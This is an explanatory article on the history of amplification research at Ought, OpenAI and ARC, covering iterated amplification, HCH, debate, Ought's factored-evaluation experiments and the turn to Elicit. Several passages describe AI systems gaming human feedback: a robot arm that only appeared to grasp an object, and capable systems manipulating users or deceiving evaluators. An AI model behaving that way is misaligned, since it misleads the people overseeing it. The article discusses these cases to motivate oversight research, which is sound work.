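# Why Ought, OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center moved away from amplification research

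## What was amplification research, and where was it done?

Amplification is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not judge unaided. A person facing a hard question splits it into easier subquestions, gives those to assistants (people or AI models), and combines the answers. The researcher Paul Christiano turned this kind of delegation into a method for training AI called iterated amplification. Around 2018 and 2019, OpenAI, where Christiano worked, and Ought, a small nonprofit, were both working on it in San Francisco. By 2022, their main projects had other names, and Christiano had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

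### Where human feedback stops working

Amplification addresses a weakness in a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model to the choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behavior, and it puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

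exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards summed over each clip. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The method is limited by how well evaluators can judge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues that helped evaluators judge depth.

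On harder tasks, people may not notice when a model's work is bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such work or take in enough of it to grade someone else's. Economic policy could be judged by growth several years later, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late. Rewarding something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, encourages a capable system to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users.

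### How iterated amplification works

Call the person H, and call the model after n rounds of training A(n). In the amplification step H receives a question, writes subquestions, passes each to a copy of A(n), reads what comes back and composes an answer. In the distillation step a new model, A(n+1), trains to reproduce directly the answers that H and the copies of A(n) produced together. H then works with copies of A(n+1), and the cycle repeats:

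A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))).

At the start the model answers at random and H ignores it, so the model first learns to copy the simple answers H can give alone. H can then use the model's answers to handle questions one step harder, and the model learns to answer those in turn. For this, H only needs to be able to divide a task into smaller ones and do the smallest. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrated this with the security example. A person who could not defend a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

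Human time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model that learns to choose subquestions and combine answers as H does. This model works with copies of the main model to generate most of the training data.

The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Cotra (2018) explained the parallel in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the search's outcome. Go's rules determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how H divides questions and combines the results.

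### A small example

Suppose the question is "Was this a double-blind study?" and the material is a long medical paper. H can split the question into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The first question can be split again into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew if they were in the placebo group. To find out whether there was a placebo, one assistant picks out the paragraphs about placebos, and others each read one of those paragraphs and say whether it reports a placebo. The assistants who read single paragraphs don't need to understand trial design and never see the rest of the paper.

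If every question splits into three, down to four levels below the root, answering the top question takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. Ten levels would take 88,573. Nobody could run such trees for every question, so the scheme needs distillation. If A(0) is useless, A(1) imitates H alone and does the work of one call. A(2) imitates H with three copies of A(1) and does the work of four calls, and A(3), A(4) and A(5) do the work of 13, 40 and 121. One call to A(5) therefore replaces the whole four-level tree, provided each round of imitation was accurate. Each training example for A(5) required one contribution from H and three calls to A(4).

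The tree is used only to make training data. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps without breaking them up, because dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces is often inefficient.

### What each round has to preserve

Amplification is meant to make a model more capable while keeping it aligned. Christiano uses "aligned" in a fairly narrow sense. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want. Such a system can still make mistakes.

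Cotra listed conditions that seemed necessary, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must produce a faster copy of its overseer without introducing new aims or losing things the overseer cares about. Amplification must not introduce new aims either, so a group of aligned assistants must also be aligned as a whole. At least some people must be able to keep improving their work by delegating, with no limit below what an arbitrarily intelligent system could do. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, spelled out another condition, that each amplification must add more ability than the following distillation loses.

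The second condition is hard to meet because errors accumulate. If each of the 121 calls has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and any one failure spoils the result, the tree fails about 70% of the time. Nguyen described one remedy, which is to give every subquestion to several copies of the model and let them check one another. If three copies vote and their errors are still independent, the failure rate in this example drops below 4%, but the tree needs three times as many calls. Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, though, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all. The proposed defense was to show each copy very little, in the hope that short, simple inputs rarely trigger bad behavior.

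### HCH and factored cognition

If the rounds went on forever, with unlimited data and perfect imitation, the model would settle at a point where further amplification changed nothing. In January 2016, Christiano had named that endpoint HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on. In an interview with AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described it as one model of a good answer, the one a human would give with more thought and more resources. HCH is impossible to build, but it is useful as a target. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) pointed out that a model trained toward HCH can be only as safe and as capable as HCH itself. If hard problems require flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, the method falls short however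 well the training goes.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that a tree of people can do hard thinking in small pieces, with each person seeing little of the context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduced it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics. Next, you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but reply at once. Then each copy gets 100 assistants of its own. The problem is to work out which questions you could now answer and which you never could. The hypothesis can be false even if distillation works perfectly, and people can test it without training any model.

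### Debate, and how the methods are related

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, a closely related method that they found while trying to understand amplification better. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

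"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, chosen by opponents who each have reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case. The method depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

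RLHF can be used for tasks that people cannot do themselves but whose results they can recognize as good. Debate and amplification aim at tasks where people need help even to recognize a good result. Irving and colleagues compared RLHF to NP, the class in complexity theory of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With perfect play, debate before a fast but limited judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. The kind of recursion amplification uses reaches the same class. They offered this as an analogy, since it assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power.

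In practice, amplification has independent copies answer the subquestions, whereas in debate a debater answers them in defense of a position. Amplification also needs a person who can think of the right subquestions, while in debate the opponent does this. If a judge can compare any two destinations, two rounds of debate are enough to find the best one, but an amplification tree has to get deeper as the list of destinations gets longer.

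RLHF can be part of amplification as well as a simpler alternative to it. Christiano and colleagues used plain imitation for the distillation step, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward model from the assisted human's judgments and training against it. A lab that adopts RLHF has therefore not necessarily abandoned amplification.

### The three organizations

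At OpenAI, Christiano developed these ideas with Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and others. OpenAI announced iterated amplification in October 2018. It said the idea was in its very early stages and had been tested only on toy algorithmic problems, but was presenting it because it "could prove to be a scalable approach to AI safety". It also said it was working to apply human feedback, debate and amplification to more realistic problems. A week later, Christiano (2018) began collecting his essays on the approach in a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*. He also ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to his profile (*Paul Christiano*) at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

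Ought worked on the human side of amplification. Andreas Stuhlmüller, formerly of Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought, whose mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave it $525,000, and Christiano was also a donor. Ought wanted to train models on deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people thinking in many small, explicit steps. If that worked, models could imitate the steps and iterated amplification could build on them. Ought's mid-2018 update described two prototypes for dividing up questions, a web app called Mosaic and a command-line program called Patchwork. At that point it had run only informal trials with single users. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made a general case for experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems, because machine learning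 could not yet handle realistic discussion in natural language, and the problems on the human side might appear only in such discussion.

In ARC's case, unlike the other two, the change to explain is one in Christiano's own research, because his hopes for amplification predate the organization. He set up ARC in 2021 as a nonprofit for theoretical research on intent alignment, with himself as its only researcher, and hoped that leading laboratories would adopt its results. In August 2019, he had told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that he was relatively optimistic about amplification. He wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, and thought that even if iterated amplification was not the answer, it probably shared subproblems with whatever was.

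| Date | Organization | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI | Publishes its work on RLHF with DeepMind |
| March 2018 | Ought | Publishes a review of ways to divide up cognitive work |
| May 2018 | OpenAI | Proposes debate |
| October 2018 | OpenAI | Announces iterated amplification |
| June 2019 | Ought | Presents experiments on dividing up the judging of answers |
| January 2020 | Ought | Issues a technical report on those experiments |
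| January 2021 | OpenAI | Christiano leaves |
| April 2021 | ARC | Christiano announces the new center |

By 2022 Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. OpenAI's alignment team was working on human feedback and on critique models, which point out flaws in another model's output for a human evaluator. ARC was studying how to get a model to report the information it has. Whether evidence against amplification caused these changes may differ by organization, and the answer depends partly on how much of amplification remained in the new work.

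## What did Ought's experiments with people find?

From September 2018 until about the end of 2019, Ought had groups of people work on reading comprehension questions and programming puzzles in small pieces, with tight limits on how long each person could work or how much each could read. The experiments did not show that people can do hard thinking this way, but most were too exploratory to rule it out.

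### Splitting up the work of answering

In July 2018, Ought planned to move from single users to groups of about five, with a human manager handing out the tasks. The manager's job was harder than expected, so Ought built automatic scheduling into Mosaic, its web app.

In the last two months of the year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to contribute to one small piece of a question.

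A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The sessions ended after an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It also thought the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problem unnecessarily hard, and came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each piece. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants with all the background information and no time limit. Oracles answered the subquestions that people could clearly handle by splitting them further, so that everyone else could work on those where this was in doubt.

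Ought hesitated to draw conclusions about the hypothesis itself. Factored cognition had seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and the SAT questions had probably not tested its hardest part. Stuhlmüller explained the following year that the experiments so far were meant to improve the setup, not to gather data. He thought scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake.

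A second experiment, the relay, left out the tree of questions so that Ought could see what strategies people would invent. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

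That result is better than it sounds, because many of the chains stopped before they had a fair chance. The players put in 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and Goldhaber and Evans had expected a relay to be substantially slower. Lack of time doesn't explain what happened in the longest chain, where 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A one-line bug stayed in the code to the end because it was hard to find in the ten minutes each player had. On another problem, the players' answer was off by about 0.00000001.

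One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and needing his whole ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem. This gives factored cognition a little support, since the hypothesis is about such self-contained jobs. But somebody has to create those jobs, and relay players had to do it within the same ten minutes. Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been particularly informative. The groups found the problems hard, and he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was the reason.

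### Why Ought switched to judging answers

Both experiments were about factored generation, in which people split up the task of producing an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which people split up the task of judging experts' answers. For example, a participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation might have to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same task.

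Ought gave four reasons in its October 2019 update. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their abilities out of small steps. It makes more sense to use their answers and find a way to tell which are good. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, just as a sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve.

Another reason was that any interesting question in the experiments needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Ought could shrink the tree by having experts act as oracles and answer whole branches, but then somebody had to choose which branches people should still work through. An adversary could make that choice, and would win by finding a branch where splitting up the question fails. With experts supplying answers and an adversary attacking them, the setup was already close to factored evaluation.

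The remaining reason for the switch was that factored evaluation produces judgments of better and worse, which can serve as a reward in training. A record of people splitting up a question gives a model something to imitate, but if the model can't imitate it exactly, the record doesn't show which deviations are harmless and which are serious. Stuhlmüller compared the two approaches to two versions of amplification, one that distills by imitation and one that distills by reinforcement learning, so the switch was a change within amplification research. Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that many applications would need a learned reward, and Ought expected real systems to combine generation and evaluation.

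### One honest expert and one malicious expert

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) starts with someone who is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery and does not feel like the best person to make the decision. They have to rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot check. Ought created a similar gap in knowledge artificially by letting experts read a text that the judge could not.

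In Ought's game, a judge has to decide what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters of the review, which is never all of it. Two experts have read the whole review. One gives an honest answer, and the other gives a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The experts may not lie about quotes or where they appear in the review, so the judge can rely only on the quotes. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

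Each of those questions starts a new round of the game. Both experts answer it, and a different judge decides which answer is honest, asking further questions if necessary. The process ends when judges choose without asking anything. If every judge asked all six questions for three levels, and the judges below them asked none, a single root question would require 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 decisions.

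The method is useful for supervising AI only if the honest answer wins even against a very capable deceiver, and human participants may not find the best ways to deceive. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest one. If the honest expert won reliably under those conditions, that would be strong evidence for the method. Losses are harder to interpret because the malicious expert's advantages may have caused some of them.

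These experiments were much larger than the first ones. Ought said more than 60 participants were putting in a combined total of over 150 hours a week. In October 2019, after several months of these experiments, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on album reviews.

Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Many of the strategies they found suited only the rules of this game or the Pitchfork reviews, but a few looked more general. One contractor suggested splitting each answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each. Christiano and William Saunders, who had joined Ought that May, proposed always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, and then following it. Another strategy had the experts set out a complete argument in a standard format at the start.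 Ought thought that none of these was enough alone, and that a few people would have to concentrate on the problem.

Participants of every skill level also made mistakes, and a judge who misread a question could give the malicious expert an undeserved win. Ought began looking into "ensembling", the human counterpart of letting several copies of a model vote. But this multiplies the work, and the trees were already too large. In the most extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions for more than two months without anyone selecting an answer to the root question. An unfinished tree provides no evidence for or against a strategy. Ought responded by making the game more like debate, with a version called Most Interesting Branch in which the two experts agree to explore just one path and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

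Shah saw clear progress since Ought's previous update but thought the work was still too exploratory for any big conclusions. Ought decided that its own staff would develop the strategies and test them in small steps, beginning with single-layer trees.

### Early attempts to automate the splitting

Ought also trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to break up questions in two narrow areas. It wanted to estimate when language models might take over from its participants.

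The first was a public dataset, Complex Web Questions. One of its questions is what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. Ought's system used GPT-2 to split each question into subquestions, looked those up on Google and combined the answers. It got about 30% of the questions right.

The other area was numerical estimation. To estimate how many cells a certain tiny frog has, a person might ask for the volumes of the frog and of one of its cells, then divide. GPT-2 learned to break down estimates this way only when the examples followed a rigid format, and its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. That figure may understate how often its steps were good, because there may be several good ways to split up one estimate.

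Ought also tested how much human data it would need for automation. It found a power law, in line with earlier research: halving a model's error on new examples requires k times as much data, where k depends on the task. It called the GPT-2 results initial and weak evidence that training general language models to split up questions might be promising.

### Judging arguments about movie reviews

Ought published its most careful experiment, "Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time", in January 2020. It replaced the open-ended questioning with short arguments written in advance. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a "root claim" about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, whether or not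 it was true, by writing subclaims and supporting them with quotes. Another expert added quotes that counted against each step.

Each judge saw one step and not the rest of the argument. Some judges had to say how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes. Others had to say how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought compared three versions of each argument:

- At depth 0, judges saw the root claim alone.
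- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, the argument had a layer of subclaims between the quotes and the root claim, with an average of 4.2 steps to judge.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. If four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail a threshold of 50%. If even one step failed, the method rejected the root claim.

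Ought collected 2,722 judgments but analyzed only 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile used | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
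| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of trees before Ought left out two.)

At depth 2 the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, so its precision was 10/11, or 0.91. There were 24 true claims in all, so its recall was 10/24, or 0.42. It was right about 34 of the 49 claims (10 true and 24 false), an accuracy of 0.69.

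Always answering "false", without looking at any evidence, would have been correct for 25 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.51. The method was correct for nine more. Accuracy slightly understates how well the method did, because always answering "false" never identifies a true claim, and Ought cared most about whether the claims the method accepted were true. If acceptance were unrelated to truth, the chance of finding at least 10 true claims among 11 accepted ones would be about 1 in 560.

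That calculation would be valid if Ought had set the percentile and threshold beforehand. But it chose them after seeing the data, from thousands of possible combinations, and some combinations will fit any 49 trees well by chance. The depth-0 column shows roughly how large this effect can be. Those judges had no evidence, and their straight guesses were right about only 20 of 51 claims. Yet with fitted settings they reached a precision of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.55.

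The best settings for depth 2 are also odd. Each argument had about 32 judgments, and the first percentile is practically the lowest of them, so one judge who rated a step well below 23% could cause the whole argument to be rejected. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.55. A proper test would apply the fitted settings to new trees.

The comparison between depths matters most for factored cognition, because the hypothesis depends on larger trees doing better than small ones. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges had also seen more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400.

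Evans (2020) announced the study on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Ought wanted to move on to deeper trees and eventually to claims about whole collections of books, but it turned to building a product instead. The researcher Wei Dai later asked under Evans's post whether this had been the last update, since the results did "not seem very conclusive", but nobody replied there.

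### Where the errors came from

To find out why the method failed, Ought examined each depth-2 tree, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. The other 28 verdicts were correct, three more than always answering "false" would have achieved.

People's mistakes explain a good part of this. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, and their average answer was usually above 50% even for false claims. Experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing quotes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve wrong rejections, and some of the root claims were not clearly true or false. More training and checking could reduce such errors, which are weak evidence about whether people can divide up thinking.

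The rules caused other errors. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a movie's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the movie's politics and was excited that the movie was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer in fact cared about the artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and no quote could show that something was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine wrong acceptances. (In an obfuscated argument, a problem OpenAI encountered in its work on debate, neither side can locate the faulty step.) Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own.

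It also proposed larger trees, because single steps were still too complicated, again in eight of the nine cases. But the weakest-link rule is harsher on larger trees. A depth-5 tree that branched as much as these depth-2 trees would have about 150 steps. If judges correctly passed each valid step 99% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with a flawless argument would pass only about a fifth of the time. To make depth-5 trees reliable, as it wanted to, Ought would have needed far more consistent judgments or a more forgiving rule.

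A few errors come closer to being evidence against the idea itself. One expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists with two quotes, which called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from details scattered through the review, such as that one of them has finished college. Write S for the claim, q for the short quote and t for the full text. Ought described many of the false claims this way:

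P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quote makes the claim likely. The whole text makes it very unlikely, but no 200-character quote from the text has the same effect. True claims had the same problem. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without ever saying that it is good, and indirect or ambiguous evidence of this sort contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Ought expected larger trees to handle these cases. If they could not, factored cognition would fail for any question whose answer depends on the overall impression of a text. The experiment stopped at depth 2, so it cannot settle whether larger trees would work.

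Success on such tasks would also have left open whether people could write down general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts. Stuhlmüller acknowledged "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples of factored cognition, which showed people splitting up particular problems, such as estimates. He thought the general procedures would be harder to get right, but people would need them to go far beyond what the person in charge could do alone.

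In Ought's 2022 *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the staff said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. After a failure, they often couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. They called the findings brittle and thought they were unlikely to hold in real use.

### Wentworth's critique and the replies

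John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people should already have known that humans are bad at dividing up thinking. His "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" (2022) was deliberately one-sided, and he warned that his considered views were more favorable. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies perform badly, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because coordination and clean ways of passing work between people are scarce. A lawyer and a business owner can write a contract together, for example, but he would expect a better one from an owner who also knew the law.

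Wentworth relied on the relay for experimental evidence. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the official account, but it matches only in part. Goldhaber and Evans reported messy notes and little success, but they also described players who quickly built on each other's work and solved a puzzle. The relay was also a poor test of HCH, because it had no tree of separate subquestions. Wentworth did not discuss the experiments with album or movie reviews, which were closer to what amplification requires.

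He also recalled that in the summer of 2019 he asked Christiano what the fallback would be when Ought's experiments failed, and that Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research.

Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, replied briefly under the username jungofthewon. She wrote that people could trade real-world examples for and against factorization forever, and that she was more interested in how alignment researchers could learn from results, for instance by registering their predictions in advance. Wentworth objected that everyday examples are by far the easiest evidence to get and the most plentiful. He also argued that factorization has to work for the large majority of real problems, so an endless supply of counterexamples would show that it fails.

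Stuhlmüller criticized the form of Wentworth's post. He wrote that a rant leaves other people to correct its errors and work out a more balanced view. Wentworth accepted this but thought the benefits were worth it. A few days later, in Ought's *AMA*, a staff member called the post an interesting perspective.

Other researchers answered the comparison with bureaucracies, which these replies did not address. Shah argued that copies of one AI model would have less office politics than human employees. The copies could also work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and reuse it everywhere, whereas a company has to train every new person. Wei Dai pointed out that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of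 about 20 people who basically shared a goal. He also thought that in a huge tree, persuasive but wrong messages would tend to spread upward even if everyone in it meant well.

The relay's results don't show which of these views is right, because both sides had expected it to go badly. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one of the harder puzzles. He remained hopeful about large groups of AI copies after the results were known.

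## Why did Ought turn to building Elicit and then spin it off?

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and spent the following year building Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Elicit became a research assistant in 2021 and a separate company in 2023. Ought described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition and never presented these changes as giving up on the idea. That description is accurate about how the software works, but much less so about the questions Ought had tried to answer with its experiments.

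### From forecasting to literature review

In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought explains why it started with forecasts that depend on human judgment. People need these forecasts when there is too little data for a statistical model, such as when predicting whether the US Supreme Court will overturn a particular ruling. Such forecasts are also part of most decisions. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on ads has to estimate its revenue with and without the ads.

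Forecasting also posed the problem amplification was supposed to solve. A model trained to imitate people would probably not get far beyond human ability, and reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which a forecast about the next decade cannot provide. Ought thought that doing better than people would probably require factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, all of them unproven. It called forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally". Elicit would eventually suggest how to break a question into parts, and the user would check them.

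The tool available in 2020 did very little of this, so users still did nearly all the thinking. A user entered probabilities for different ranges of a quantity, such as SpaceX's value in 2030, and Elicit drew the matching curve, even if the ranges overlapped or the numbers were inconsistent. It also saved the user's notes and earlier versions.

In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, published on December 16, 2020, Byun (2020) invited people to try new Elicit features that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A user could teach Elicit an "action" with a few examples and no code, and Elicit would apply it to thousands of publications or datasets. Ought wanted the features to help forecasters with the early steps of their work.

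Those early steps became the main product. Ought had also built Ergo, a programming library for forecasters. It later explained that it stopped developing Ergo because, for many questions, forecasters were held back by the research and reasoning that a good forecast requires, not by a lack of forecasting software. In a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Byun said Ought decided to build a product at the start of 2021. Elicit already existed by then, so she presumably meant the research assistant.

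Ought chose literature review because researchers asked for it. About 30% of those signing up said they most needed help with it, by far the largest group, according to Ought's April 2022 plan, *Elicit*. Researchers also had explicit rules for reviewing evidence, which Ought could copy and measure its software against. Elicit had 1,500 users a month after about seven months of work on literature review, and about 10,000 by August 2022.

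Ought never published a post-mortem on the experiments. Its *Updates*, a list of announcements, goes from the January 2020 report on arguments to a $3.8 million round of donations and then to forecasting. Wei Dai posted his question under Evans's post in about 2023, three years after the post was published, and also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment proposals that rely on factored cognition. By then Ought had explained at length why it was building a product, but not what it had concluded about the hypothesis.

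### Ought's reasons for building a product

In August 2022, during Ought's question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked why its approach was better than working directly on alignment. Ought replied that no single approach was best, but that building a product suited its research unusually well. The research was about reasoning steps that people endorse, which are hard to study without people who care about good reasoning and have real problems to solve. The staff member who answered doubted that Ought would be building a product if it were working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC had taken up.

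The staff also liked building things. Users gave them faster feedback than pure research did, and the prospect of improving people's research soon motivated them. In the experiments, they had struggled to choose tasks and couldn't tell what a failure meant. Planning to deploy a product helped them better judge which research was likely to be useful. They thought alignment research would have to move from theory to practice at some point, and that some groups should develop the two together, especially if advanced AI might arrive soon.

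Ought also wanted Elicit to prove that there was a better way to do certain complex tasks, so that other developers would adopt its method "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". This is the most demanding of Ought's reasons, because it requires Elicit to perform about as well as systems built without that method.

Ought gave these explanations more than two years after the experiments ended, while it was recruiting staff to work on Elicit. They are still believable, partly because the founders had wanted to build tools all along. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that he had tried to start a company before founding Ought, but it seemed too early. He set up a nonprofit research lab instead, to work on the problem until it was clearer how machines could reason. Byun said that they were both product people at heart, and that research has an effect only when someone else puts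 it into a product. Ought might therefore have turned to a product even if its experiments had gone well.

The experiments probably did influence the timing and form of the change. The staff said the findings were too brittle to rely on in real use, which is a good reason to stop running that kind of experiment. That brittleness doesn't show that people or models cannot divide up thinking, and Stuhlmüller doesn't seem to have concluded that it does. In a later forum comment, Stuhlmüller wondered how much other researchers' negative results on short debates were due to showing the judge so little, and how much to the way they had let people interact with the models.

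Ought saw risks in combining research with a product. The most useful feature for users might teach Ought nothing about alignment, and sometimes the best way to improve the product would be to use a larger model. The staff also worried about splitting up tasks unnecessarily. They expected that it would be harder to make good choices about these issues if Ought were a for-profit company.

### Supervising the process

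*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives Ought's theoretical case for Elicit. It describes a spectrum of AI systems. At one end, developers adjust all the parts of a system together to improve a final score. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a part that looks like a model of the world, but training shapes it only to help choose good moves, so it need not represent anything a person would recognize.

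At the other end of the spectrum, every part has a job that makes sense on its own, and people trust the system because they understand how the parts fit together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

If you wanted to know whether iron supplements would help you, a process-based system could first clarify what kind of iron and what benefit you mean, then search for papers. It would check whether each paper addressed the question, whether it was a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether it had serious flaws. It would discard the papers that failed these checks and summarize the rest. If none were left, it would broaden the question and search again.

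Building such a system requires someone to split a long task into short tasks that are meaningful on their own. People can demonstrate these short tasks or judge how well a model does them. Ought called splitting tasks this way the fundamental problem and identified it with factored cognition. Deciding how to split a task is itself a task, so the system could eventually do that too.

Ought expected this to make AI more useful for work whose results are slow to appear, such as long-range policy. If developers rely on outcomes alone, AI may get better at persuasion much faster than at planning, and Ought wanted to correct that imbalance.

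Ought also expected the method to be safer because a capable system trained on measurable results may learn to deceive its evaluators, much the same reason Christiano gave for amplification. When people approve each part for its role, the system has no overall score to game, though each part could still fool the person judging it.

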